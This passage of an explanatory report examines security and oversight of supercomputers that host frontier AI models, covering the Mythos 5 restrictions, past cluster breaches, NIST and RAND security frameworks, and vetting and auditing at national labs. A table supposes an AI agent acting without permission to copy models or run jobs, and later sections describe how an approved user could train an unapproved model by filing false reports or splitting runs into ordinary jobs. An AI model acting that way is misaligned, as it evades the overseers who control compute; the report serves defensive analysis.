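|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | US government | OpenAI, with a copy at the laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Solstice (planned) | Public-private partnership | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Probably Argonne, within the contract |
| NAIRR | Many agencies, universities and companies | The researcher, or the company that supplies the model | Each provider, for its own part | Each provider, for its own part |
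| JUPITER | EuroHPC | The tenant, on the host's storage | The Jülich centre | The Jülich centre |
| Isambard-AI | British public sector | The tenant, on the host's storage | The University of Bristol | The University of Bristol |
| Rented cloud | The cloud company | The tenant, on the cloud company's storage | The cloud company sees usage, the tenant sees content | Either |
| Developer's service | The developer or its cloud company | The developer | The developer | The developer or its cloud company |

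Governments can stop the work in any of these rows by law.

### How the NSA lost Mythos 5

In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, discovered how much they relied on Anthropic as a supplier. They had been using its Mythos 5 model, which is especially good at finding weaknesses in software.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting Mythos 5 and its general-purpose counterpart, Fable 5. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or transfer them within the United States. The government wanted to bar all foreign nationals from using them, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping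 US Order*, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer. It called the order a misunderstanding and tried to have access restored.

A week later, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

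The NSA lost its Anthropic tool because another part of the US government restricted the company, not because Anthropic chose to withdraw it. An agency that depends on a company's service also depends on every regulator, court and cloud provider that could interrupt that company's business, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the agency's own conduct.

Allies had even less warning. TechSpot reports that the order locked Britain's AI Security Institute out of systems it was evaluating. The institute's priority on a national supercomputer did not help, because Anthropic kept the models' weights and the institute could not run the models without them.

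The government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that more than 100 organisations, including government agencies, regained access. The Commerce Department didn't publish its criteria for choosing these trusted partners, according to GovCon Wire. That would make it hard for other hosts to plan for a similar order.

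A copy on a closed network would probably have been safer, at least for a while. Nobody could have disabled it from outside, although officials could still have ordered the host to stop using it. But the June order covered transfers within the United States, so a laboratory still waiting for the weights of Mythos 5 would also have had to wait for a licence.

### Should commercial AI run beside nuclear research?

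Continuity is one argument for bringing the weights in-house, but the laboratories mostly emphasise what AI can do for their work. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) argues that AI would speed up the design and production of weapons and help to detect nuclear, biological and cyber threats. The laboratory also cites its experience of combining AI with secure computing, and offers to evaluate how safe and reliable AI systems are. The paper is a request for sustained government investment, so it says little about the risks.

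Part of the case for hosting companies' AI at Los Alamos is easy to accept. The United States stopped live nuclear tests in 1992, and the laboratory uses simulations and old test data to check that the weapons still work. Researchers can't send such data to a company's public service, so any AI that helps them with it has to run inside the classified network. The laboratory's leaders also admit they are no longer ahead. Aric Hagberg, who leads its computational sciences division, told Keating that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

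In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supports the partnerships but thinks they create new security risks. Classified weapons systems are on closed networks, which are harder to attack though not immune. People train AI models, prepare data and collaborate through cloud services on less restricted systems around those networks. If companies develop commercial AI on these less restricted systems, a spy trying to steal a company's model could also pick up information related to nuclear work.

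Officials who found a foreign intruder in such a system could mistake commercial theft for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal and retaliate more strongly than they otherwise would. Wentz notes that this might also deter some attackers, because stealing AI secrets would become more dangerous. Both effects are plausible, but Wentz gives no example of either. Deterrence would also require attackers to know that the systems were close together and to care about the added danger.

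Wentz is more convincing about partners. As the laboratories strengthen their defences, attackers have more reason to target the companies and universities that share their data. The Trump administration has proposed an American Science Cloud to make scientific data easier to use across government, industry and universities, and each new member would add another way in for attackers. Wentz proposes verifying the identity of everyone who gets access and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. He also wants the government to designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more threat intelligence and faster help after an attack.

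Venado runs a finished model on a closed network, so it largely avoids the mixed systems that worry Wentz. The main new risk there is to OpenAI, whose weights are now stored in one more place, though a heavily guarded one. Solstice could fit his description much better if companies develop their own models on it alongside federal research. Separating tenants can make a shared machine safer, but the separation has to hold against an intruder who already has a valid account.

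The two kinds of secret, model weights and nuclear data, may not stay separate. Los Alamos now proposes to use its experimental data, including data from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research". Neural networks can memorise parts of their training data, so a model trained on this data could contain nuclear secrets in its weights. Anyone who stole the model might also get those secrets, and the laboratory would have to guard every copy as carefully as the test data.

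## How have supercomputers been breached, and what protects them now?

In most well-known attacks on supercomputers, the intruder came in by the same route as ordinary users, using a stolen login or a compromised remote-access service. Nobody has shown that any of these attacks involved a frontier model, but an intruder who can copy a missile simulation from shared storage can also copy a model's weights.

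### An alleged ten-petabyte theft in Tianjin

In February 2026 someone began selling what they claimed were files from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including Chinese defence agencies. Yee reported for CNN in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* that an account called FlamingChina had posted samples on Telegram, including documents marked "secret" and renderings of bombs and missiles. The sellers claimed to have more than 10 petabytes and wanted hundreds of thousands of dollars for all of it.

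Almost everything known about the method comes from a person who claims to be the thief. Marc Hofer, a security researcher who blogs as NetAskari, contacted this person on Telegram. According to Hofer's *NSCC hack*, the person got in through a compromised VPN, a service for connecting to an internal network from outside, and took about six months to copy the data. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told CNN that the way the thief moved the data made an alarm less likely, but he found nothing remarkable about the technique.

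SOFX's *FlamingChina Spent Six Months Inside China’s Military Supercomputer Before Anyone Noticed* (2026) adds that the centre's network had no internal divisions, so a single point of entry gave access to every client's data. SOFX presents the hacker's story as fact, but CNN couldn't verify it.

The experts CNN consulted thought at first sight that the samples were genuine, and so did NetAskari, in *China's massive data leak of military secrets*. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reports that other researchers have since cast doubt on the leak. Both groups could be partly right, because genuine samples would mean that somebody took data from the centre or its clients, but not that they took 10 petabytes. There is no public sign that the centre noticed anything before the files went on sale.

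If the figures are right, ten petabytes left over six months, at an average of 5 gigabits a second (8 × 10¹⁶ bits in about 15.8 million seconds). That would fill half of a 10-gigabit connection day and night. At the same rate, a one-terabyte model, with a trillion weights at one byte each, would take 26 minutes to transfer. Llama 2, with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, would take less than four minutes.

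Even if the seller exaggerated the haul a hundredfold, copying a terabyte would take less than two days. Someone who already knew where a model's weights were stored would therefore need far less time to steal them than the Tianjin hacker claims to have had.

### The European intrusions of May 2020

The intrusions that closed academic supercomputers across Europe in 2020 are much better documented. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives an hour-by-hour account from the University of Bath, where Davenport, a mathematician, led the response.

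Bath's machine, Balena, was small, with 3,000 cores and 400 users, half of them students. The intruders reached it from other centres with stolen login keys. SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer, lets users keep a secret key file on their own computer and put a matching public key on every machine they use. This saves a lot of typing for serious users, who collect accounts on as many machines as they can. But anyone who steals the secret key can log in wherever it works. Users can lock the key with a passphrase, but a supercomputer's administrators cannot check whether they have.

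The first warning reached Bath late on 11 May, in a forwarded email with a weak subject line. Within a day the team had confirmed that someone had entered Balena this way, but they saw no sign of administrator access. By the next afternoon they believed the intruder had compromised the machine itself, and they took it offline for nine days. They later dated the start of the attack to 3 May, so the intruder may have had eight days on Balena before anyone at Bath was looking.

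Neither Bath nor, apparently, ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, discovered the attack through its own monitoring. The Jülich centre in Germany told the German branch of Cray, a supercomputer manufacturer, which told Cray's British branch, which told ARCHER. Davenport criticises this chain, and also criticises the better-connected British centres for keeping information to themselves. Email filters also classified the Bath team's messages about the incident as spam.

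ARCHER went offline on 11 May 2020. Two days later, the university computing centre in Kaiserslautern shut down its cluster and three other systems, according to RHRK's *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure* (2020). Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* lists further incidents at the Leibniz centre, Dresden, Freiburg and the Swiss national centre. The Flemish supercomputer centre reported no abnormalities but still revoked every login key that users had uploaded before 20 May, according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020).

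The motive is still uncertain. Investigators from the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), which links research computing centres, examined two incidents and found that the intruder had used stolen SSH credentials to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. Miners earn coins by doing large amounts of calculation, so an intruder can turn stolen computing time directly into money. However, WeLiveSecurity's *European supercomputers hacked to mine cryptocurrency* (2020) notes that the two incidents may not have been related, and EGI (2020) wrote that mining software affected only some of the victims.

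Davenport and others suspect that the mining was camouflage. At Bath they found preparatory work by the intruders but no evidence either way on whether anything was taken. The intruders also seem to have used a previously unreported software flaw, which is a lot of effort if the aim was only to mine Monero. But criminals do buy and use such flaws, so this is weak evidence of espionage. Davenport writes that people outside classified circles still don't know what the flaw was. Bath's team put Balena back into service without knowing whether they had fixed the flaw.

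When ARCHER came back online, its users needed a password as well as a passphrase-protected key, according to ITPro's *Supercomputers across Europe taken down by crypto-mining malware*. This makes a stolen key less useful, though an intruder who controls a machine may also be able to record the passwords people type there. A code that changes every 30 seconds, like the one Frontier's users type, is harder to reuse than a password.

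### Fugaku, November 2026

Six years later, big scientific machines are still vulnerable. On 17 November, Haslam (2026) reported in *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* that the research institute RIKEN was investigating a suspected breach of Fugaku, once the world's fastest supercomputer. Someone had installed unauthorised software and might have stolen the personal data of more than 4,000 users. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* that by 21 November RIKEN had taken Fugaku offline and still didn't know what had left its network.

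These are early reports, and the details may change. But RIKEN, like Bath, could establish that an intruder had been there but not, at least at first, what the intruder had taken. A company with model weights stored at either site would want to know that first.

### Staff who mined cryptocurrency at a nuclear laboratory

Some people who misuse supercomputers work at the sites that run them. The best-known case happened in Sarov, a closed city in Russia, at the institute where Soviet scientists made their first nuclear weapon. Its supercomputers are on a network isolated from the internet, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*. In February 2018 the institute announced that it had caught employees trying to use its equipment to mine cryptocurrency.

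The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) reports that three employees mined bitcoins from May to September 2017, mostly on computers that nobody else was using, and caused $17,700 in damage. The court sentenced one, Andrei Rybkin, to three years and three months in a penal colony for offences that included spreading a computer virus. Another received a suspended sentence, and the third was fined $7,000.

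It isn't clear how much of the mining happened on a supercomputer. The Moscow Times describes the machine as one of Russia's most powerful, but Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) describes unused work computers on the institute's local network.

Press reports at the time of the arrests said that the security department noticed when the engineers tried to connect to the internet. Miners need a connection because they earn nothing until they send their results to the cryptocurrency's network. Someone who secretly trained or ran an AI model could do without one, because they could carry the results out later or read the model's answers on the screen. Sarov's isolation may have helped expose the miners, but it would help much less against an employee with an unapproved model.

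### The four zones in NIST's guidance

Each of these intruders had to get from one part of a machine to another, and the American standards agency NIST organises its advice around those parts. Guo and colleagues meant their 2024 guide to be conceptual, so it has no checklist. A companion document, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security measures to supercomputers. The draft (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) included 288 measures and adjusted or commented on 60 of them. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, May 2026) also has 60 tailored measures.

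NIST's guidance is voluntary for organisations outside government. It also doesn't automatically cover American national security systems, which presumably include the classified network where Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3.

**The access zone** contains the login nodes and is the only zone connected directly to outside networks. The draft calls for multi-factor authentication here, which requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a separate device. Once inside, users, and potentially intruders, can move between nodes under the same identity without another check. Hosts often never require users to prove their identity again, because an interruption could stop work that has been running for days.

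**The management zone** contains the scheduler, the logs and the configuration tools. Administrators should enter it by a route that ordinary users don't share, because on some machines a person with administrator powers on one compute node effectively has them everywhere. In 2020 the intruders got administrator powers on at least some machines. Investigators also found what was probably a tool for altering logs, which is why it is valuable to keep copies of the logs on a separate system.

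**The computing zone** contains the compute nodes. Users should be able to reach only the nodes the scheduler has assigned to them, and only while their jobs last. The host should clear GPU memory between jobs, since it could still hold a previous tenant's data, including model weights. Hosts usually can't keep a list of permitted programs, because researchers constantly write and change their own.

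**The storage zone** contains the shared file systems. Users can open their files from other zones but can't log in to the storage servers. This protection is limited because the computers that connect to the storage usually enforce the permissions, so an attacker who controls one of them could read everything. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend encrypting files separately for each user or group, so that even an administrator can't read them without the key. This protects an AI model's weights in storage, but the machine normally has to decrypt them to run the model.

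The draft also ranks the zones for logging, because detailed logs of a whole supercomputer would be enormous and could slow it down. The management zone comes first, then the access zone, then storage and computing. This order makes sense for catching an intruder who wants administrator powers, but less sense for catching unauthorised AI, which would run almost entirely in the computing zone.

### How Alps puts this into practice

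The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), one of the victims in 2020, now runs Alps, a machine with 10,752 Nvidia GPUs. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 27 days. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes how the centre has adapted Alps for AI researchers. Its co-authors include Thomas Schulthess, who directed the centre during the 2020 attack.

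CSCS uses software to divide Alps into separate clusters for different communities, including one for AI researchers. Each cluster has its own services, and the centre is also dividing the storage between tenants. If SOFX is right about Tianjin, the network there lacked this kind of division.

AI researchers bring some risks that other scientists mostly don't, because they download models and software packages from strangers, and either can contain hidden malicious code. CSCS encourages users to keep their software in registries that scan for known weaknesses, and it warns them about models from unknown sources. Schuppli and colleagues also report attempts to use their machines to run a captcha cracker, a program that defeats the tests websites use to tell people from bots. They don't say who was responsible, so it could have been an intruder or a legitimate user.

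A firewall monitors all outgoing internet traffic from Alps, flags suspicious activity and can block the source while staff investigate. CSCS wants to be able to cut off a single node or job quickly, which would be a big improvement on 2020, when the usual response was to shut down the whole machine. CSCS bans users from collecting large amounts of web data on Alps. Websites might respond by blocking the centre's addresses, which would affect every user.

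These rules are mostly meant to protect the infrastructure. CSCS tries to be a neutral provider and leaves most ethical questions about its users' work to other institutions and to peer review. That is reasonable for a scientific host, but it means that a user running an unapproved model with a valid account and normal traffic might not attract much attention.

### Limits on outgoing data

Watching outgoing traffic is most useful if the host also limits it. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte of weights would take about nine days to steal. Extending that to six months would require a limit of about half a megabit a second. Anthropic introduced such limits around its model weights in 2025. They suit AI companies well because users need only a model's answers, which are tiny compared with the weights.

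Scientists are a harder case because many of them need to move terabytes of results. Supercomputers often have special nodes for such transfers, and Guo and colleagues note that these nodes commonly have no conventional firewall because it would slow them down. The draft overlay suggests letting the traffic through and inspecting a copy instead. The host would then learn of a theft only after data had started leaving. At the average rate claimed for Tianjin, 380 gigabytes would leave during a ten-minute delay.

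A host with both kinds of tenant could keep valuable weights in a separate partition with a strict limit and leave the rest of the machine open. This would protect the weights but not everything an AI company cares about. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on security for AI companies, considers the secret of a better training method much harder to protect than weights, because it may be only a couple of lines of code (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*).

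### Air gaps

A computer with an air gap has no connection to outside networks. An air gap would have stopped the 2020 intruders, who moved from centre to centre over the internet, and it would prevent a remote thief from copying weights at any speed. People can still carry files in and out, as OpenAI's representative did at Los Alamos, and offenders may already be inside, as they were at Sarov.

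An air gap also makes a supercomputer useless for much of its usual work. Researchers at Bath, Edinburgh and Jülich had accounts on one another's machines because they worked together, and the intruder used those accounts to move between the machines. Few universities would give up this shared access to protect results they intend to publish anyway.

### The cost in speed and openness

Guo and colleagues write that many users value security only as long as it doesn't slow the machine much or get in the way of research.

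If a host restarts every node after each job to clear it, and a restart takes ten minutes, the restarts use about 1.4% of the machine's time with 12-hour jobs and nearly 8% with two-hour jobs. On Frontier, 1.4% is equivalent to leaving 135 nodes idle. A host that trains one big model for a month would hardly notice the lost time, but a host that runs thousands of short jobs would.

Software updates can take up more computing time. Balena allowed jobs of up to a week, so before an update its administrators had to stop new jobs and wait for the old ones to finish. If every node were busy with a week-long job, the average node would sit idle for half a week. Doing this every month would waste more than a tenth of the machine's computing time. Bath updated Balena once a year instead. When the attack came, Balena was running an old version of its operating system, and the company that had assembled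 the machine had gone out of business. Davenport doubts that faster updates would have stopped this attack, since nobody had a fix for the flaw. They would still help with the many flaws that do have fixes. Bath's next machine has two sets of its main control nodes, which normally lets staff update one set while the other keeps running.

Guo and colleagues also consider encrypting the traffic between nodes impractical for now, and instead suggest private networks that outsiders can't reach. The overhead of encryption would probably be especially high in an AI cluster, where GPUs exchange data constantly during training.

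Multi-factor login adds perhaps half a minute to a working day and doesn't slow down any calculation, so there is probably no good reason for a large machine to be without it.

### Which defence helps against which kind of misuse?

Most of these defences are designed to stop attacks by outsiders or users, and they rely on the host being honest. They protect much less against the other kinds of unauthorised deployment, as the table shows.

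| Defence | Outsider with a stolen login | Approved user, unapproved work | Host hiding its own work | AI agent acting without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Stops many attempts | No help | No help | Little help, since the agent uses a real login |
| Separate management zone | Protects the scheduler and logs | Protects the scheduler and logs | No help, since the host controls it | Protects the scheduler and logs |
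| Isolation of tenants | Protects other tenants | Protects other tenants | No help | Protects other tenants |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down theft | Slow down theft | No help | Slow down an agent copying a model |
| Air gap | Stops remote intruders | No help with work done inside | No help | Keeps the agent inside, where it can still run jobs |

An approved user could train an unapproved model on their own allocation without breaking through any of the defences in the table, so someone would have to notice the job itself. A dishonest host is worse, because it operates all of those defences and could exempt itself from them.

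### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines the five security levels usually used to measure how well model weights are protected. The levels are based on which attackers a host can keep out, rather than on its equipment. A host at level 1 can probably keep out amateurs, and one at level 2 can probably keep out professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds organised criminals and insiders, and level 4 adds routine operations by the most capable states. A host at level 5 could withstand such a state even if stealing the weights were one of its top priorities.

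In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, while a few might have begun on level 4 and some were much further behind. Companies don't publish this information, so the estimate is informal and comes from someone who works with them. Thiergart also leads an effort to bring American companies to level 5, and so has some interest in showing how far they have to go. The estimate is a year and a half old, and the companies may well have improved since.

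It also covers AI companies, and no comparable estimate seems to exist for supercomputer centres. The 2020 intrusions suggest that many European machines were then at level 2 at best, since a level 3 host should be able to stop ordinary criminals. If the intruders were spies pretending to be criminals, as Davenport thinks possible, they were harder to stop, and the intrusions are weaker evidence of poor basic security. The breach at Fugaku makes it hard to assume that every centre has caught up. Venado, on its closed and guarded network, is probably much more secure than any academic machine, but there is no public assessment of that either.

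A frontier company that put its weights on an ordinary scientific supercomputer might therefore be moving them somewhere less secure than its own data centre. This doesn't matter for an open model, since anyone can download the weights, but if the model is closed, the company and the host would be sensible to agree on a security level in advance and have somebody test whether the host meets it.

Level 5 would be very expensive. Thiergart expects it to involve air gaps and much simpler systems, because every extra component gives an attacker another chance. Governments protect their most secret programmes by vetting staff slowly, dividing information into small compartments and having people work where the machines are. But AI companies employ many foreign engineers, compete on speed, and would struggle to persuade their staff to move to the desert. Thiergart wants to adapt the governments'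 methods where possible and invent replacements for the rest.

Thiergart is unsure whether a company could keep running its models for users under level 5. Venado shows that this can work for a few laboratories, but a company with millions of customers couldn't ask them all to come inside a closed network.

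## Who decides who gets access, and who checks?

Most of a supercomputer's defences do not protect it from people the host has let in. At the US national laboratories, staff check an applicant's identity, nationality and research topic before opening an account. After that, they rely heavily on the project's leader to tell them how the project is using the machine. Outside auditors visit, but their published reports mostly cover security procedures, budgets and buildings.

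### From application to account at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it. The laboratory's computing facility, OLCF, gives time on Frontier to projects, and a person must be on a project to get an account. Researchers compete for the larger allocations through programmes such as INCITE and ALCC, as Cross-Facility Workflows' *Identity Management* explains. Others apply for time that OLCF's director can allocate.

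Suppose a chemist wins supercomputer time to simulate a catalyst. As the project's principal investigator, or leader, the chemist must sign OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) before OLCF will process any accounts. The chemist gives their citizenship and country of birth on the form. Laboratory staff review the project description under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The staff set extra conditions if the project involves controlled technology.

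The chemist also promises to keep all work within the approved scope and to report any change, so that the laboratory can reassess the export controls. But these reports are officially meant to catch controlled technology, so if the chemist switched to training a language model, a reviewer might have no reason to ask whether the model was risky.

Each member of the team then applies online, and the chemist approves each one. OLCF mails new users a login token, asks them to verify their identity, and activates the token when it approves the account. OLCF turns away applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and its general policies also list Sudan.

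Private companies can apply too. They sign OLCF's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024), which includes the same export-control review. OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024) sets further security rules for proprietary research. Projects with health records or controlled military technology face the strictest conditions. Staff check the nationality of every new member, and the project has to keep sensitive information out of its file names, job names and scripts. The naming rule protects the data but leaves even fewer clues in the usage record about what those jobs do.

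Other laboratories have similar procedures. At Argonne, foreign nationals provide a passport number, immigration documents and a CV before the project's leader approves them, according to ALCF's *Request an account*. Export control covers the machines as well as the research. Berkeley Lab warns that NERSC's machines contain some technology from their manufacturer, Cray, that foreign nationals can't access without an export licence.

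The process is older than modern AI. A 2008 flow chart from Oak Ridge's computing centre, NCCS, already shows the leader's approval, identity checks, screening against lists of restricted parties and yearly reapplication. These steps all help establish who a user is, which is what a laboratory worried about foreign spies most needs to know. They are much less useful when a trusted chemist decides to use the machine for a different purpose.

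### What happens after approval

OLCF can find out what a job computes. Users have no right to privacy on its machines, and the laboratory can monitor everything they do there without notifying them. Administrators can read all the data and log in as another user. But OLCF's policies set no schedule for comparing jobs with their approved purposes.

The routine check is a quarterly progress report from the leaders of the big competitive projects. If the report is a month late, OLCF stops accepting the project's jobs. After three months, everyone on the project loses their login. OLCF can also take back up to 30% of the remaining allocation from an INCITE project that has used less than a tenth of its time by 1 May. In OLCF's example, a project that has used 50,000 of its million core-hours loses 285,000.

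A project leader who used the whole allocation for unapproved AI and sent false reports on time would avoid both penalties. The rule on unused time also gives projects a small incentive to find something to run.

A council at OLCF meets weekly to consider individual requests for exceptions, such as a longer time limit or a block of reserved nodes. Anyone who wanted to train a model for a month without interruption would have to request an exception and presumably explain why, but could avoid this by splitting the training into ordinary 12-hour jobs.

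All users must reapply every year. Project leaders must report anyone who leaves the project, and OLCF can revoke access from a user who poses a security, safety or operational risk. OLCF also disables unused accounts, after six months according to its general policies or after a year according to the project leader's agreement. When a project ends, its members have 30 days to retrieve their data, and OLCF deletes any that remains after 90 days. An auditor arriving a year after the project ended might still find the usage record, but probably not the files needed to explain it.

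### Central banks and private firms

Much less is public about access to central bank clusters. The Dallas Fed gives an email address for requesting access to the BigTex cluster. It doesn't publish vetting or audit rules alongside it, though it may well have internal ones.

The same bank hosts a research centre for confidential government statistics, where Dallas Fed guidance requires users to get a security clearance. Researchers who want tax data also go through a review by the tax authority. Strict checks make sense here because the tax records could do far more harm if misused than BigTex's processors could.

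In 2020, the users of the Kansas City Fed's Bear cluster were mostly economists, research assistants and data scientists, plus some risk modellers from other parts of the bank. Some had co-authors at universities. Lougee and colleagues describe monitoring every node, mainly to stop one user's program from exhausting the memory and crashing everyone else's. They also ran training courses and judged them by how much cluster use increased afterwards. One research assistant's use rose until it reached the maximum allowed. Staff are unlikely to see growing use as a warning sign if they count it as a success.

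The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City is stricter about the engineers who run its clusters. A job notice limits applications to US citizens and to permanent residents who have lived in the country for at least three years and intend to become citizens.

A trading firm with its own cluster can decide who gets an account, and such firms rarely publish their rules. They have good reason to vet users carefully, because an employee could copy a trading strategy and take it to a rival. This vetting protects the owners' secrets, but no outside reviewer had to approve the change when High-Flyer's cluster began training language models.

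### Who audits the machine?

The table shows the usual American arrangements. An authorising official is the senior official who reviews a federal system's security plan and test results, accepts the remaining risk and allows the system to operate. An inspector general is an official inside a federal agency who can investigate that agency independently.

| Who checks | What they may inspect | How often | Public report? | Do they look at what jobs compute? |
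|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's staff | Logs, files and running programs | Continuously, if they choose | No | They can, but the standard records mostly show who ran a job |
| Internal audit | The organisation's own records and procedures | On a plan the organisation sets | Rarely | Seldom; they check who had access |
| Authorising official | Security plan and test results | Every few years, or on a rolling basis | No | No; they approve the system |
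| Inspector general | The agency's records, and its contractors' | Cybersecurity every year, other subjects by choice or after a complaint | Usually, without the sensitive parts | They could, but usually check security, management and spending |
| National audit office | Most government programmes | When the legislature asks or the law requires it | Usually | Seldom; they check how well the agency runs its programmes |
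| Financial supervisor | A regulated firm's books, systems and controls | About yearly for banks, often less for funds | No | Only if it affects customers, markets or the firm's stability |
| Outside security assessor | Whatever the contract allows | Often yearly | Rarely | No; they test whether an intruder could get in |

Inspectors general have the best combination of access and independence for this purpose. They can ask a laboratory for its job records, and nobody at the laboratory can veto the report.

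Central banks are harder to audit. Each Federal Reserve bank has its own internal auditors, and the Federal Reserve Board oversees all twelve banks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, can examine much of the Federal Reserve System, but the law bars it from auditing deliberations on monetary policy, which draw on economic forecasts. A central bank could therefore accept an audit of who logs in to its cluster but object, with some justification, to an audit of what its economists calculate.

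### What published audits have found

In September 2022 the Department of Energy's inspector general received a complaint about the buildings that house Oak Ridge's supercomputers, including Frontier. The inspector general's report, *Allegation Regarding Computing Facilities Maintenance and Calibration* (2023), describes the complaint, which concerned the calibration of instruments and the upkeep of pressure relief valves. The inspectors confirmed it, according to Law360's *Watchdog Warns Of Poor Supercomputer Facilities Oversight*. Data Center Dynamics dates the report to 29 November 2023, more than fourteen months after the complaint, so a month-long training run that began when the complaint was made would have finished long before the report came out.

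The DOE Office of Inspector General's *UT-Battelle, LLC, Costs Claimed under Department of Energy Contract No. DE-AC05-00OR22725* (2023) reviews what Oak Ridge's contractor charged the government in 2017. The auditors questioned about $395 million, meaning that officials still had to decide whether the government should have paid it. Three of the six recommendations were still open when the office last updated its summary.

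The most relevant evidence on access comes from the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), which covers the whole department. Inspectors issued 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years, and made 73 recommendations. Managers at two sites rejected nine of the recommendations. Some access problems arose because managers hadn't noticed, or hadn't acted on, the risk of people having access they didn't need. The inspector general withheld the details because they could help attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the findings involved a supercomputer.

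Two months later, the accounting firm KPMG identified eight areas for improvement in how the department governs its cybersecurity. One was outdated contracts, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). Outdated contracts matter because contractors run most of the laboratories, and the department's security rules generally bind them through their contracts.

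At NASA, the weakness was management. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's High-End Computing Capabilities* (2024) is one of the few public audits specifically about supercomputers. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, one scientist was responsible for the machines at two research centres while also doing a job in Earth science, and the office of NASA's chief information officer wasn't directly involved. Someone with two jobs is unlikely to have much time to check whether researchers are doing the work they proposed. GovExec (2024) reports that the auditors also called the machines "oversubscribed and overburdened".

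GAO also reviewed cybersecurity for selected major NASA projects and made 16 recommendations in a March 2025 report. It restricted access to the report because of sensitive details and later published another version.

None of these audits was meant to compare jobs with their approved purposes. They could still make unauthorised AI less likely, because a host that removes unnecessary accounts leaves intruders fewer ways in. But an auditor could find every account in order at a laboratory where an approved user was training an unapproved model.

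### Testing a model is different from auditing a machine

Several government bodies test AI models, but this is separate from overseeing the computers that run them. Testing measures what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a network, while an audit of the computer checks who can use it and how well its owner protects it. Even thorough testing would not reveal that someone had copied a model to a cluster without permission. Someone who secretly trained a new model probably wouldn't submit it to the government for testing.

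In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the center's main concerns.

In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

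Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they can't opt out of the NSA's designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the agency decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to discover a mistake.

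The NSA is also a customer. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Access could mean using a company's service, running a copy on a government system or testing a model's security. Kosiba didn't name any participating companies or confirm that the pre-release scheme was fully working. The White House had told developers that the scheme would exclude open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which would also be the easiest for an unauthorised user to bring to a cluster.

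The agency may have more influence than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei doesn't name his sources for this, and it is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme. But a developer might well agree to a request the government couldn't enforce, especially after officials restricted Mythos 5 in June.

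### How independent are the testers?

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent director. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. These details come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

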